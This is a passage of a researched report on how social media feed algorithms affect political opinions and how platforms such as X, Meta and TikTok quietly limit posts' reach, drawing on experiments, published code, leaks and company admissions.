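The researchers attribute the difference to whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for a few hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about twice as common, at 33% and 32%. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations made up 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists made up 27.3% and 21.5%.

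People with the algorithm turned on started to follow some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists, so switching it off no longer removes those accounts' posts from their feeds. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day, and the algorithm leads her to follow five activists who each post 20 times a day. If she later returns to the chronological feed, those five accounts supply 100 of its 300 daily posts.

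Gauthier and colleagues compared participants' chronological feeds after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been switched to the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Turning the algorithm off made no such difference, because people kept following the same accounts.

Because feeds were assigned at random, the algorithm probably changed whom people followed, though only 556 people in that part of the experiment shared their account names. It is less certain that the new accounts then kept people's opinions from shifting back. Nobody in the study had the algorithm turned on and then off again, so the claim that the shift does not reverse is an inference from two different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely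 to use X for news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but the groups may have differed in ways no survey recorded, such as how much people wanted to control what they saw.

The study also cannot show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, attributes this to engagement, because the most engaging political posts on X at the time were conservative, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Gauthier and colleagues think the owner's preferences can matter, but they cite earlier research that found the algorithm already favoured the right well before Musk bought the company. X has since replaced the ranker they tested in 2023.

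### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings toward the parties | Political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological instead of ranked | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm turned on | 7 weeks | No detectable change | More conservative |
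| X, 2023 | Algorithm turned off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or up | 7 days | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 colder toward the other party | Not a main outcome |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | Not a main outcome |

The experiments in the table that turned an algorithm off agree: on Facebook, Instagram and X, people who moved from a ranked feed to a chronological one kept their opinions. The results on X are therefore consistent with those from Meta, although readers often set them against each other. Turning an algorithm on is a different test, and only Gauthier and colleagues have run it at this scale. No experiment has tested whether Facebook's ranker also shaped opinions when people first used it, an effect the 2020 studies would have come too late to detect.

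The length of an experiment explains little about the size of its effect. Showing people fewer hostile posts for a week measurably changed their feelings, while three months of a chronological Facebook feed did not. Six months of altered feeds in 2024 had a smaller effect than a week of heavier changes on X alone.

The size of the change to hostile content probably matters more. Participants in the Piccardi experiment saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile by the researchers' definition. The extension removed about 15 of those from view. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts on Facebook, people saw about 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day. The gap is more than tenfold, though the comparison is rough because the two classifiers detected different things. Quattrociocchi made a similar argument in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's)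 algorithm can influence political polarisation*, that changing whose views people see often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

This explanation does not fit well with one result from Facebook, where a chronological feed cut uncivil content almost in half without changing how people felt about the other party. The feed also showed them more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which may have cancelled the benefit, but that is a guess.

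X also carries more politics than Facebook. Political posts were about half of what participants saw on X in 2023, compared with 6.9% for the median Facebook user in 2020. Piccardi and colleagues made their sample more political by accepting only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded a quarter of those they screened. The difference in content between the platforms may be why X's feed moved opinions and Facebook's did not, but that is still conjecture, because no team has run the same experiment on both and reported the effects on political views separately for each.

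The results also depend on what researchers measure. Measures of polarisation track how far apart two sides are, or how much they dislike each other, so they can miss a movement in one direction. If everyone's views on immigration shifted equally to the right, the distance between the parties would not change. The shift that Gauthier and colleagues found was in opinions about particular policies and events, while party loyalty and dislike of the other side, which tend to be more stable, did not change. In the Bluesky experiment, eight weeks of engagement ranking changed how hostile people believed others to be.

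Even the disagreement over affective polarisation is narrower than the headlines suggest. Most of the estimates that Nyhan and colleagues called near zero were within 0.03 standard deviations of it, and Stray and colleagues called an effect of 0.027 significant. An effect of that size would probably have been just large enough for the Facebook study to detect.

### One person's feed and a whole network

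All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020. The Nyhan study included 23,377 of them, about one in 10,000, and altered the feeds of only half. If a participant had 300 friends who were typical users, the chance that even one of them also had an altered feed was about one in 70. Participants' friends kept reading, resharing and arguing under the normal ranking, and participants saw the results.

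Like the Bluesky experiment, the Facebook studies were too small to affect which posts do well, so people had no reason to change what they posted either. Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological-feed test could not measure how ranking changes what people write.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials work well when one person's outcome does not depend on another's, as with a headache pill. Polarisation arises between people, so a trial that treats individuals one at a time may miss most of it.

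Stray and colleagues expect that changing the feed for all users would reduce polarisation more than they measured, because people would adapt what they post and less polarised people would share less polarising posts. Their extension also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. This is plausible, but a network-wide change could also have a smaller effect or increase polarisation. If everyone had a chronological feed, for example, campaigns and activists could post every few minutes, and their posts might fill a feed that had looked calm to a few thousand volunteers.

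A platform could test this by changing the feed for entire cities, or for groups of users who mostly interact with one another, and comparing them with similar groups that kept the old one. Outside researchers can change only what volunteers see, so they cannot run this test without the company's help.

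## How platforms reduce reach without removing a post

Piccardi's team moved hostile posts far down people's X feeds without deleting them, and most participants did not notice. Platforms do much the same to posts they choose, usually without telling the author. They do this by labelling posts and writing rules for how their software should treat each label.

### From label to limit

A classifier or human reviewer assigns a post, or a whole account, to a category such as spam or adult content, and the platform stores that decision as a label. When someone opens the app, a program checks the labels on each post the ranker has chosen against a list of rules. One rule might leave out any post labeled as spam if the viewer does not follow its author.

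Because labels and rules are separate, engineers can use one label for several purposes, and a new rule can affect every post that already carries the label. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blogger's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, describes settings that limit a label to certain countries or viewers, make it expire, or tie it to an experiment. The blogger could not tell how often X uses these settings.

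A platform can limit a post in five ways. The harshest is to drop it from the feed, which on X can also remove the replies beneath it, according to JOPR. A milder way is to put it behind a warning screen that the viewer must tap through, as X does with some adult content and graphic violence. The platform can also stop recommending the post, so that it appears only in the feeds of people who follow the author, or leave it out of search results. Or it can lower the post's ranking score, so that it appears lower in the feed.

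X's *Our approach to recommendations* lists the kinds of posts the company tries not to recommend, including posts that promote weapons or regulated drugs, posts X considers marginally abusive, and posts its software flags as possible violations but no human has reviewed. X acknowledges that some of these flags may be mistakes. Followers can still see all of these posts, but X tries to keep them out of strangers' For You feeds, the top of reply threads, the Explore page and push notifications.

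Platforms can also reduce reach by labelling a whole account. Many adult performers on X found a notice that the company had labelled their accounts as potentially sensitive, according to 404 Media's *Elon Musk Is Making His Advertising Crisis a Problem for Sex Workers*. The notice warned that X might exclude their posts even from the Following timeline, so their own followers might not see the posts.

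### Four kinds of shadow ban

*Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) cites a scheme by Risius and Blasiak that sorts shadow bans into four types. Under a ghost ban, only the author can see the post. A search ban removes the post from search results, and a search suggestion ban removes it only from the suggestions that appear as someone types. Downtiering ranks the post lower.

An author can check for three of the four methods with a friend's phone, by looking for the post, searching for its exact words, or typing the first few letters of the account's name. Downtiering is harder to detect because anyone who looks for the post can still find it, and only its position in other people's feeds has changed.

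Platforms use the term "shadow ban" more narrowly than most users do. In 2018 Twitter denied that it shadow banned anyone, and defined the practice as making posts undiscoverable to everyone except their author, without the author's knowledge. Only a ghost ban fits that definition, so a company can truthfully deny shadow banning while it keeps posts out of search and recommendations. According to Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026), X still avoids the word but acknowledges practices that most users would call shadow banning.

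### Stricter rules for strangers' posts

X applies two sets of visibility rules, and the set for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow contains 26 more checks, according to JOPR. X can therefore leave a post out of the feeds of people who don't follow its author while still showing it to followers.

X limits posts from strangers more readily than posts from followed accounts, partly because of how engineers set the classifiers. Suppose 10,000 posts include 100 pieces of spam. A cautious classifier might flag 60 pieces of spam and only 5 legitimate posts, but it would miss the other 40. A "high-recall" classifier might catch 95 pieces of spam, but it would also flag 300 legitimate posts. X uses high-recall labels against posts from strangers, where a mistake does the viewer little harm, and lets posts from followed accounts through because the viewer asked for them.

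Instagram's engineers make a similar trade-off on Explore, the app's page of recommended posts. They advise using only precise filters, which remove few posts, while the software gathers candidates, and leaving finer filtering to the ranking stage.

Hiding posts from non-followers affects small accounts most. An account with a million followers can still reach them, while a new account with 50 followers loses nearly everyone. X's tool, Under the hood, shows authors very little about these limits. Its report for Roboin Blog's author for July 2026 showed that two of 383 posts had the label SPAM_HIGH_RECALL, so X did not recommend them to non-followers. The report did not identify the two posts, so the author could not judge whether they looked like spam.

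### How X handles spam in replies

X handles replies through a separate process, which Onyx Digital Intelligence traced through the August code. Before any model runs, a filter skips threads where the original poster has fewer than 1,000 followers, replies by accounts with a high internal reputation score, and replies by accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to government bodies, officials and multilateral organisations.

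A language model reads the remaining threads and picks out replies that look like coordinated spam. The software discards the result if the model picked only one post, if the newest reply is not among those picked, or if the original author has already replied to the account that posted the newest reply. Otherwise, it sets the ranking score of the picked replies to zero and labels them RiskyHighVizReply.

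The 1,000-follower threshold applies to the account that receives the replies, so it gives small accounts less protection from spam but does not exempt small spammers. The reason recorded in the code is that spam in such threads has a low "blast radius". The threshold covers only coordinated spam, and the same file contains another spam filter for threads between accounts with up to 15,000 followers, so small accounts probably have some protection.

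The exemption for government accounts is incomplete. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, an earlier post, reported that the software skips these accounts, but a closer reading found a second process that includes them. In threads where the original author or the person being replied to has more than 15,000 followers, a language model scores replies from 0 to 3, including those from government accounts. If a reply scores zero, the software checks whether the account is exempt before attaching the label, but it saves the zero either way.

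Suppose a bakery and a ministry post equally bad replies under a film star's post, and both replies score zero. Only the bakery's reply gets a label, which the Under the hood tool could count in its monthly report. The blogger inferred that the tool would show the ministry nothing. The file that Roboin Blog downloaded supports this, since it has entries for labels but none for ranking scores.

All of this comes from one person's reading of the code, though the posts name the files and settings so others can check them. JOPR's account of the same release does not cover reply spam. The code cannot show how often an exempt account gets a zero, or whether X runs the process exactly as published.

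### Borderline content

In his November 2018 essay *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would demote "borderline content", meaning posts that come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Demoting these posts is more contentious than demoting spam. He wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. His examples were suggestive photographs that stop short of nudity and offensive posts that fall outside the definition of hate speech.

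Zuckerberg proposed showing a post to fewer people the closer it came to breaking Facebook's rules, so that authors would gain nothing by approaching the limit. He rejected stricter rules because Facebook's research suggested that engagement rose as posts neared the limit, wherever the company set it. If Facebook banned suggestive photographs, the posts just inside the new limit would attract the extra engagement.

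The penalty has to be steep for this to work. Let s be a post's closeness to the line, from 0 to 1, and suppose its engagement without a penalty would be 100 × (1 + s). A mild penalty might multiply that by 1 − 0.3s and a strong one by 1 − s.

| Closeness to the line (s) | No penalty | Mild penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 128 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 139 | 19 |

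Under the mild penalty an author still gains by being more provocative. Only the strong penalty reverses the incentive.

Facebook did not publish the data behind this argument, and its chart of the pattern had no numbers. The 2025 toxicity study offers some independent support, since people were more likely to open the comments under toxic posts, but it did not test posts that came close to breaking a platform's rules.

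Software cannot measure how close a post comes to breaking a rule. A classifier only estimates how likely the post is to break it. An estimate of 60% may mean that the post is nearly hate speech, but the post may also be a harmless joke the classifier cannot interpret, or a clear violation in unfamiliar slang. A platform that demotes posts according to that estimate therefore penalises some of them for being hard to classify.

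Recommending a post less often can greatly reduce its reach. YouTube began to recommend fewer borderline videos in January 2019, and in December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to. Facebook did not publish a list of the kinds of content it demotes until September 2021.

### Meta's limits on political posts

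Meta's next broad limit depended on a post's subject. In January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, Zuckerberg told investors that users did not want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. In February, Facebook began tests that showed fewer political posts to a small share of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and soon afterwards in the United States. It exempted posts from official government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities.

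Facebook explained part of its method that August. For political posts, the ranker would give less weight to how likely someone was to comment or share, and more to how likely they were to respond negatively, for example by asking to see fewer such posts. Once a classifier recognised a post as political, the ranker could score it differently, so Facebook didn't need a filter. It extended the changes worldwide in July 2022.

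Meta took a blunter approach on Instagram and Threads, its text-based app, in February 2024. It announced that the apps would stop recommending political content from accounts people did not follow, unless users changed a setting. Meta described political content as potentially related to laws, elections or social topics, which could easily cover a swimming teacher's video about a council's plan to close a pool.

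Meta justified the limits by saying that people had asked for less politics. That is a reasonable basis for a default, but the Instagram rule also overrode evidence of individual users' interests. Someone who watched political videos every evening would stop getting recommendations for them from accounts she didn't follow until she found and changed the setting. The rule did not single out a party or viewpoint, but it reduced posts' reach because of their subject, by more than audience interest explained, so it was topic suppression under a published rule.

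Since late 2022, Instagram has let creators and businesses see whether their posts break its recommendation rules, then edit or delete them or appeal, according to PhoneArena's *Twitter will soon tell you if your posts have been secretly restricted*. An appeal could help the teacher only if the classifier had wrongly labeled her video political.

Meta reversed its approach to political content on January 7, 2025, in the announcement that also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Meta would rank political posts from followed accounts like any other post and recommend more political content to people whose behaviour suggested they wanted it. Instagram and Threads then let users choose less, standard or more political content, with standard as the default. By default, how much political content a person sees depends on their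 predicted interest, and people who want less must change the setting.

Kaplan also wrote that Meta had been demoting too many posts because its software predicted that they might break a rule. He said the company would drop most of these demotions and require more confidence for the rest.

### Why platforms keep quiet

Platforms defend not telling users about these limits mainly as a way to fight spam. A spammer who loses an account can open another within minutes, but one who doesn't know that his posts have become invisible may keep posting without an audience. X also withholds the written instructions it gives its language models so that people cannot easily game the system, a reason given in a comment in its published code, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence. Bekavac and Mayer, who criticize how much X leaves out, accept that publishing every moderation rule and safety threshold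 would help coordinated groups evade them.

Keeping demotions secret works best against careless spammers, however. An organised spammer can use a second account to check whether other people see his posts. An honest author has little reason to check, so secrecy may be most effective at hiding demotions from people who would have good grounds to complain.

Critics also object that authors who aren't told about a demotion can't appeal it, and appeals would help a platform find its own errors. Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten posts Meta had recently removed under its rules may not have broken them. There is no reason to expect a lower error rate for demotions, which rest on looser thresholds and which authors can seldom contest.

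X has slowly moved toward telling authors more about limits on their reach. In December 2022, Musk promised that Twitter would show people whether it had shadow-banned them, why, and how to appeal, according to Fortune (2023). In April 2023, Twitter admitted that it had not been open about limiting reach and announced public labels on some of the posts it restricted. Authors could send feedback about a label, but the company did not guarantee that it would reply or restore the post's reach. When X launched Under the hood in August 2026, it said it wanted people to be able to find out for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach, according to Social Media Today. The tool falls well short of that aim because it gives a monthly count of labels without the posts they belong to.

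The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain a restriction to the affected user, unless the restricted material is deceptive high-volume commercial content. A platform may therefore limit a bulk spammer's posts without telling the spammer.

### Four causes of low reach

If the teacher's pool video gets 300 views instead of her usual 2,000, X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* lists many possible reasons, including rule violations, viewers who have blocked or muted her, ranking, experiments, legal demands and technical problems. Most of these fall under four causes, each of which leaves different evidence.

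| Cause | What the teacher might see | What the company's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| A published demotion rule | A notice, if the platform sends one; a rule on a help page that fits her video | A label on the video and the rule that acted on it |
| An unpublished demotion rule | No notice; the same drop whenever she posts on that subject | A label, a lower weight or a filter that no public page mentions |
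| A prediction of low interest | A gradual fall; many of the people who do see the video scroll past | Low predicted probabilities and no penalty |
| A fault | A sudden fall, often across unrelated subjects, and a recovery after repairs | Error logs and a record of the repair |

A creator who suspects that a platform is limiting her video can also compare views from followers and strangers. If she usually gets 600 views from followers and 1,400 from strangers, a ban on recommending the video would cut views from strangers to almost none and leave views from followers unchanged. A dull video would normally lose views from both groups. But a ranking system that predicts little interest from strangers can produce the same pattern as a ban, so the pattern can support her suspicion without confirming it.

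Platforms disclose their limits on reach to varying degrees. JOPR found a filter in X's code for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removes some posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law. Anyone can read the filter, and its engineers quoted the statute above it, but a Brazilian who posts about a candidate is unlikely to look there. Experiments are even harder to trace. X says it constantly runs tests that may limit the reach of certain posts, and it promises to announce only the features it decides to keep.

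A filter can also limit posts wrongly while working as designed. If a classifier mistakes swimsuits for nudity, the filter acts on that label as its engineers intended, and no error appears in the logs. Someone would have to watch the video to notice that the label is wrong. Such a mistake would also affect one subject much more than others, whereas during TikTok's outage in January 2026, reach collapsed for posts on every subject at once.

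A ranker's predictions can include the effects of other causes, such as blocks and past demotions. X says that if many accounts in someone's audience block or mute them, it treats this as a strong sign that those accounts do not want the posts. People who dislike the teacher's politics could therefore reduce her reach by blocking her, without anyone at the company making a decision about her. A demotion can also affect later predictions. If a rule keeps her videos from strangers for six months, the ranker will have almost no record of strangers enjoying them, and it may go on predicting low interest after the company lifts the rule. The company could then rerun one evening's feeds with the rule switched off, find little difference, and wrongly conclude that the rule had never mattered.

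## What company documents and admissions show

A creator cannot see the labels, weights and error logs that would explain a drop in her views, but some internal information has become public. Employees have leaked rules, Elon Musk opened Twitter's files to journalists, and Meta has commissioned a review and apologised for mistakes. The people who released this evidence chose what to include. It can prove that a rule or tool existed, but it seldom shows how often staff used it or how many views anyone lost because of it.

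### TikTok's instructions to moderators

In September 2019 *The Guardian* reported on leaked guidelines for TikTok's moderators that covered subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and Falun Gong, a religious group that China bans. TikTok left some of these videos up but kept them out of its recommendations, and it could ban the author of a video about Falun Gong, according to Engadget's *TikTok reportedly censored videos critical of the Chinese government* (2019). ByteDance did not dispute that the guidelines were real, but said it had taken a "blunt approach to minimizing conflict" in the app's early days and had retired the rules that May.

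Reuter and Köver, two journalists at the German news site Netzpolitik, obtained more detail that November for *Cheerfulness and censorship*. They relied on an insider whose employment contract they had checked, and they saw several versions of the rules. Moderators had about half a minute per video and could limit its reach to different degrees. "Not recommend" kept a video out of the For You feed, "not for feed" also made it harder to find in search, and "visible to self" hid it from everyone but its author. Under the older rules, moderators limited the reach of criticism of parliamentary systems, constitutional monarchy and socialist systems, as well as most footage of protests. The newer rules allowed protests in principle, but moderators could still mark them "not for feed" if they saw a risk of violent conflict.

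TikTok confirmed that "visible to self" existed, and that it had dropped a rule in Germany that kept criticism of politicians, the police and the military out of the feed. It denied demoting videos for political reasons. TikTok had told *The Guardian* that the rules changed in May, but it told Netzpolitik that they changed "much earlier". The insider said they changed only after the September reports.

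TikTok's unpublished rules, which lowered the reach of videos because of their subject, are the strongest documentary evidence of topic suppression on any large platform. TikTok admitted part of this, but its motive is less certain. The rules protected the Chinese government from criticism, but they also covered the Kurdish independence movement and European monarchies, so the company may simply have wanted a cheerful app. When Reuter and Köver searched for hashtags about the Hong Kong protests, they found almost nothing. Some videos appeared after they contacted TikTok's press office, which is suspicious, though they could not know how many such videos people had uploaded.

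Other rules limited people's reach because of who they were. In December 2019, Köver and Reuter reported in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* that moderators had to restrict videos by people with conditions such as Down syndrome or autism to viewers in the poster's country. In Germany this cut the possible audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users", some disabled and others fat or openly gay, whose videos it stopped recommending after a certain number of views. TikTok said the rules were meant to protect these people from bullying and were never intended as a long-term solution. The rules were in force until at least September 2019.

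Another document, published in March 2020, weakens that explanation. According to The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor*, moderators had to keep videos out of new users' For You feeds if they showed "abnormal body shape", "too many wrinkles" or a crack in the wall of someone's home. The document said such videos could lower the share of new users who stayed, and it did not mention bullying. A written business reason for limiting content is rare. TikTok's spokesman said the rules were out of use by the time the journalists obtained them, while their sources said TikTok had applied them until at least late 2019. Apart from the list of 24 accounts, none of the leaks shows how many people TikTok limited.

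### The Twitter Files

Within weeks of buying Twitter, Musk gave a few journalists access to its internal messages and records. They began publishing what they found in December 2022, as the "Twitter Files". The second instalment, by the newsletter writer Bari Weiss, covered visibility filtering. ProMarket's *What's actually in the Twitter Files?* (2023) summarises the cases she described. Staff had put Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who argued that Covid lockdowns would harm children, on a "Trends Blacklist", which kept his posts from trending. They had put the talk show host Dan Bongino on a "Search Blacklist" and marked the conservative activist Charlie Kirk "Do Not Amplify". One team handled up to 200 cases a day, and a small group of senior executives decided the most sensitive ones.

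Twitter had announced in 2018 that it would limit accounts that disrupted conversations, so the practice itself was already public. The Files newly revealed the names, the labels and the fact that Twitter had not told the people concerned. When Twitter denied shadow banning in 2018, it added that it certainly did not do so for political reasons, a claim the Files were supposed to disprove.

The Twitter Files do not settle whether Twitter limited conservative accounts more than liberal ones. Weiss did not report how many accounts Twitter had limited or how they divided politically. A journalist could have found three well-known conservatives among the limited accounts whether staff had limited 5,000 on each side or 9,000 on the right. Another instalment noted that at least 96% of the money Twitter's staff gave to political causes in 2018, 2020 and 2022 went to Democrats. That is a fair reason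 for suspicion, but donations do not show which accounts staff limited or whether those accounts had broken rules.

A ranking algorithm can favour conservatives in general while staff unfairly limit particular ones by hand, so Twitter's defenders also have an incomplete argument when they cite the company's own research, which found that its algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. Twitter suspended Libs of TikTok, one of the accounts Weiss featured, six times in 2022 and kept it from trending, but it also told moderators not to act against the account without consulting senior executives. Some experts on online platforms thought the documents merely showed executives struggling conscientiously with hard cases, according to Axios' *Musk's second "Twitter Files" claims "secret blacklists"* (2022).

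Two other episodes in the Files are better evidence about whether Twitter limited topics. In January 2021 Yoel Roth, who led Twitter's safety team, asked a colleague to add "stopthesteal" and "kraken", slogans of people who believed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, to a list of terms to de-amplify. The colleague objected that this would also bury posts that argued against the claim. So Twitter had a tool for limiting a subject by keyword, and at least one senior employee wanted to use it on a political subject. The false claim had just contributed to a riot, which may justify the limit, but it would still be topic suppression.

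The other episode is Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block links to a *New York Post* story about the laptop of Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter applied its rule against hacked material and also stopped people from sending the link privately. Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, soon called the block a mistake, and the company changed the rule. Users could see the block at the time. The Files added the internal argument about it, in which one communications employee wrote that he was struggling to find a basis for the block in the company's policy.

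Musk kept the tools. A month before Weiss's report, he had announced a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach", under which Twitter would make hateful posts hard to find. The Files cover the previous management, and nobody has released comparable files from Musk's period, so people on the left who suspect X of limiting them lack the sort of evidence that Weiss had.

### Meta and Palestinian content

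Meta itself commissioned the most thorough review of one company's moderation. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Palestinians said that Facebook and Instagram were removing or hiding their posts. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent inquiry, and Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to conduct it. Meta (2022) published the findings with its response.

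BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and suggested several causes. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it flagged far more Arabic posts. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect, and Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood that dialect. Meta's rule against praising terrorist organisations also relied on US government lists that include Hamas, which governed Gaza, so Palestinians could break the rule by discussing their own government. Each wrongful removal could add a strike to the author's account, and strikes lowered the reach of later posts. Meta told people when it made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it placed their posts lower in feeds.

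Some of the reduced reach had other causes. Meta had temporarily cut the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content, whatever its subject, and two Instagram faults had affected stories worldwide on May 5 and 6. A contractor's employee had also mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a blocklist after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Instagram then hid search results for the hashtag, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest places in Islam.

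BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff had set out to harm Palestinians, but it found "unintentional bias", meaning neutral rules that affected some groups more than others. It also found that Meta had missed more violations in Hebrew. BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but it had no data on how often each group broke the rules, and it relied on the data Meta gave it. The findings still deserve weight, because a company has little reason to commission and publish evidence against itself unless that evidence is hard to deny.

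In the next war, Meta deliberately tightened its limits on comments. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that Instagram normally hid a comment when its software rated it at least 80% likely to be hostile. After the Hamas attack of October 7, Meta lowered that threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the software's estimates were accurate, seven in ten of the comments it scored at 30% would have broken no rule. Meta later confirmed the tougher moderation to the BBC, saying that a spike in hateful content had made the change necessary and that it had since reversed it. The lowest threshold applied to a place, but in practice it must have hidden many harmless comments from one side of the war.

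For *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), Human Rights Watch asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. It reviewed 1,285 reports and accepted 1,050 as suppression of peaceful speech, and in 1,049 of these the speech supported Palestinians. It sorted the cases into six patterns, including removals, suspended accounts and shadow banning, and found each at least 100 times. In more than 300 cases the user could not appeal. Human Rights Watch called the censorship "systemic and global".

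Meta replied that it makes mistakes but denied deliberate, systematic suppression, and said a thousand examples from the enormous number of posts about the war could not prove it. Meta was right about the statistics. People who felt that Meta had silenced them were the most likely to answer Human Rights Watch's call for cases, and the organisation itself warned that its cases might not reflect the overall distribution. Weiss's list of conservatives has the same weakness, and neither list shows how often the platform limited comparable posts from the other side. But Human Rights Watch showed that the errors recurred across more than 60 countries, after BSR had told Meta about several of the causes.

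In its final update on BSR's advice, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it said it was already following in 2022. It had begun sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect. It gave up on telling users more specifically why they received strikes, citing other priorities, and added that nothing in the update amounted to accepting BSR's findings.

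### Restrictions that companies blamed on errors

When companies admit a restriction, they most often call it a mistake. On July 28, 2026, Facebook users in India briefly lost access to a video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised action over leaked exam papers, which had set off the country's largest youth protests in more than a decade. Meta restored the video and said it had removed it in error (IANS, *Meta restores PM Modi's Facebook video, says removal was an error*, Prokerala, 2026). On August 5, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised to India's technology minister, and Meta blamed an "operational error" (Reuters, *Meta apologises to India for restricting PM Modi's post*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

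The apology shows that Meta blocked the video but not why. Business Today (2026) reported that Meta had blamed its automated AI filters. In *Algorithms under scanner*, Singh (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with Meta's explanation, who said that a filter for faked or edited video had flagged it. Some users, however, had seen a message about a legal request. These accounts could both be true if the software attached the wrong notice, but then Meta's notices are poor evidence of why a post has disappeared. According to ANI's *MeitY Summons Meta Over PM Modi's Post Removal* (2026), the ministry's top official did not fully accept the explanation, and officials and members of a parliamentary committee asked for a complete technical record.

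Meta sends posts from prominent accounts to human reviewers under a programme called cross-check, which once covered 5.8 million accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *When PM Modi's reel briefly vanished* (2026). The programme either failed to protect Modi's reel or did not apply to him, though he is one of the best-known people on Facebook.

Modi's critics had made the opposite complaint six days earlier. *Statement on Reports of Shadow Banning* (2026), from the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, described reports that platforms were suppressing posts about the student protests, and said the reasons were unclear. Abril (2021), in *Facebook hid posts calling for the resignation of Indian Prime Minister Modi*, reported an earlier case in which Facebook hid posts with the hashtag #ResignModi for several hours during the pandemic. Facebook said this too was a mistake and that the government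 had not asked for it. Meta has confirmed one error against Modi and one against his opponents, and after the error against Modi a senior executive flew to India and apologised to a minister.

American cases in 2025 were similar. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Instagram users who searched for #Democrats found the results hidden, while #Republicans still worked. Meta told the BBC that an error had affected hashtags across the political spectrum. The same week, *The New York Times* reported that Instagram and Facebook had blurred or removed posts by abortion pill providers and suspended some of their accounts. Meta attributed some of this to its rules on selling medicines and some to "over-enforcement". This explanation is easier to believe than the one for the hashtags, because Meta cited a published rule that an inaccurate classifier could plausibly misapply to these posts, whereas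 its statement about the hashtag error gave outsiders nothing to check.

A real error can still mainly affect one subject. The blocklist that caught #AlAqsa contained the names of armed groups, so it was far more likely to catch the name of a mosque than that of a football club. Even when a company shows that nobody intended a restriction, the people affected still lost their audience, often when it mattered most.

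### How governments influence moderation

A government can order a platform to block a post under local law, as with X's filter for Brazil's elections. Such an order leaves a legal document that someone can challenge. More often, officials report a post as a breach of the platform's own rules. If the company agrees, it removes the post under those rules, and the author may never learn that a government was involved. Israel's Cyber Unit sends companies such reports. Human Rights Watch listed Meta's apparent deference to government requests among the causes of the censorship it described.

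Officials can also threaten the company or its staff. In February 2021 Modi's government threatened Twitter employees with up to seven years in prison after the company restored hundreds of accounts critical of him, according to ProMarket. In the week of Meta's apology, police in Hyderabad had an open case against the head of Meta India over videos that allegedly showed Modi in an "abusive manner". A company under such pressure may remove or demote more content than anyone asks it to.

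The Twitter Files showed how routine such contact was in the United States. Roth exchanged more than 150 emails with the FBI between January 2020 and November 2022, some with New Year greetings and others flagging posts. After the FBI reported a tweet about rejected postal ballots, staff consulted a fact-checker and added a label linking to voting information. Joe Biden's campaign sent requests too, and a reply of "Handled" to one list of tweets became famous. At least four of the five tweets on that list contained nude images, apparently of Hunter Biden, which broke Twitter's rules. Biden was not yet in office, so the request came from a private campaign. Matt Taibbi, the journalist who published it, wrote that both parties had such access but that Democrats had more channels. In the election channel he searched, he found no requests from Trump's side, though people told him such requests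 existed.

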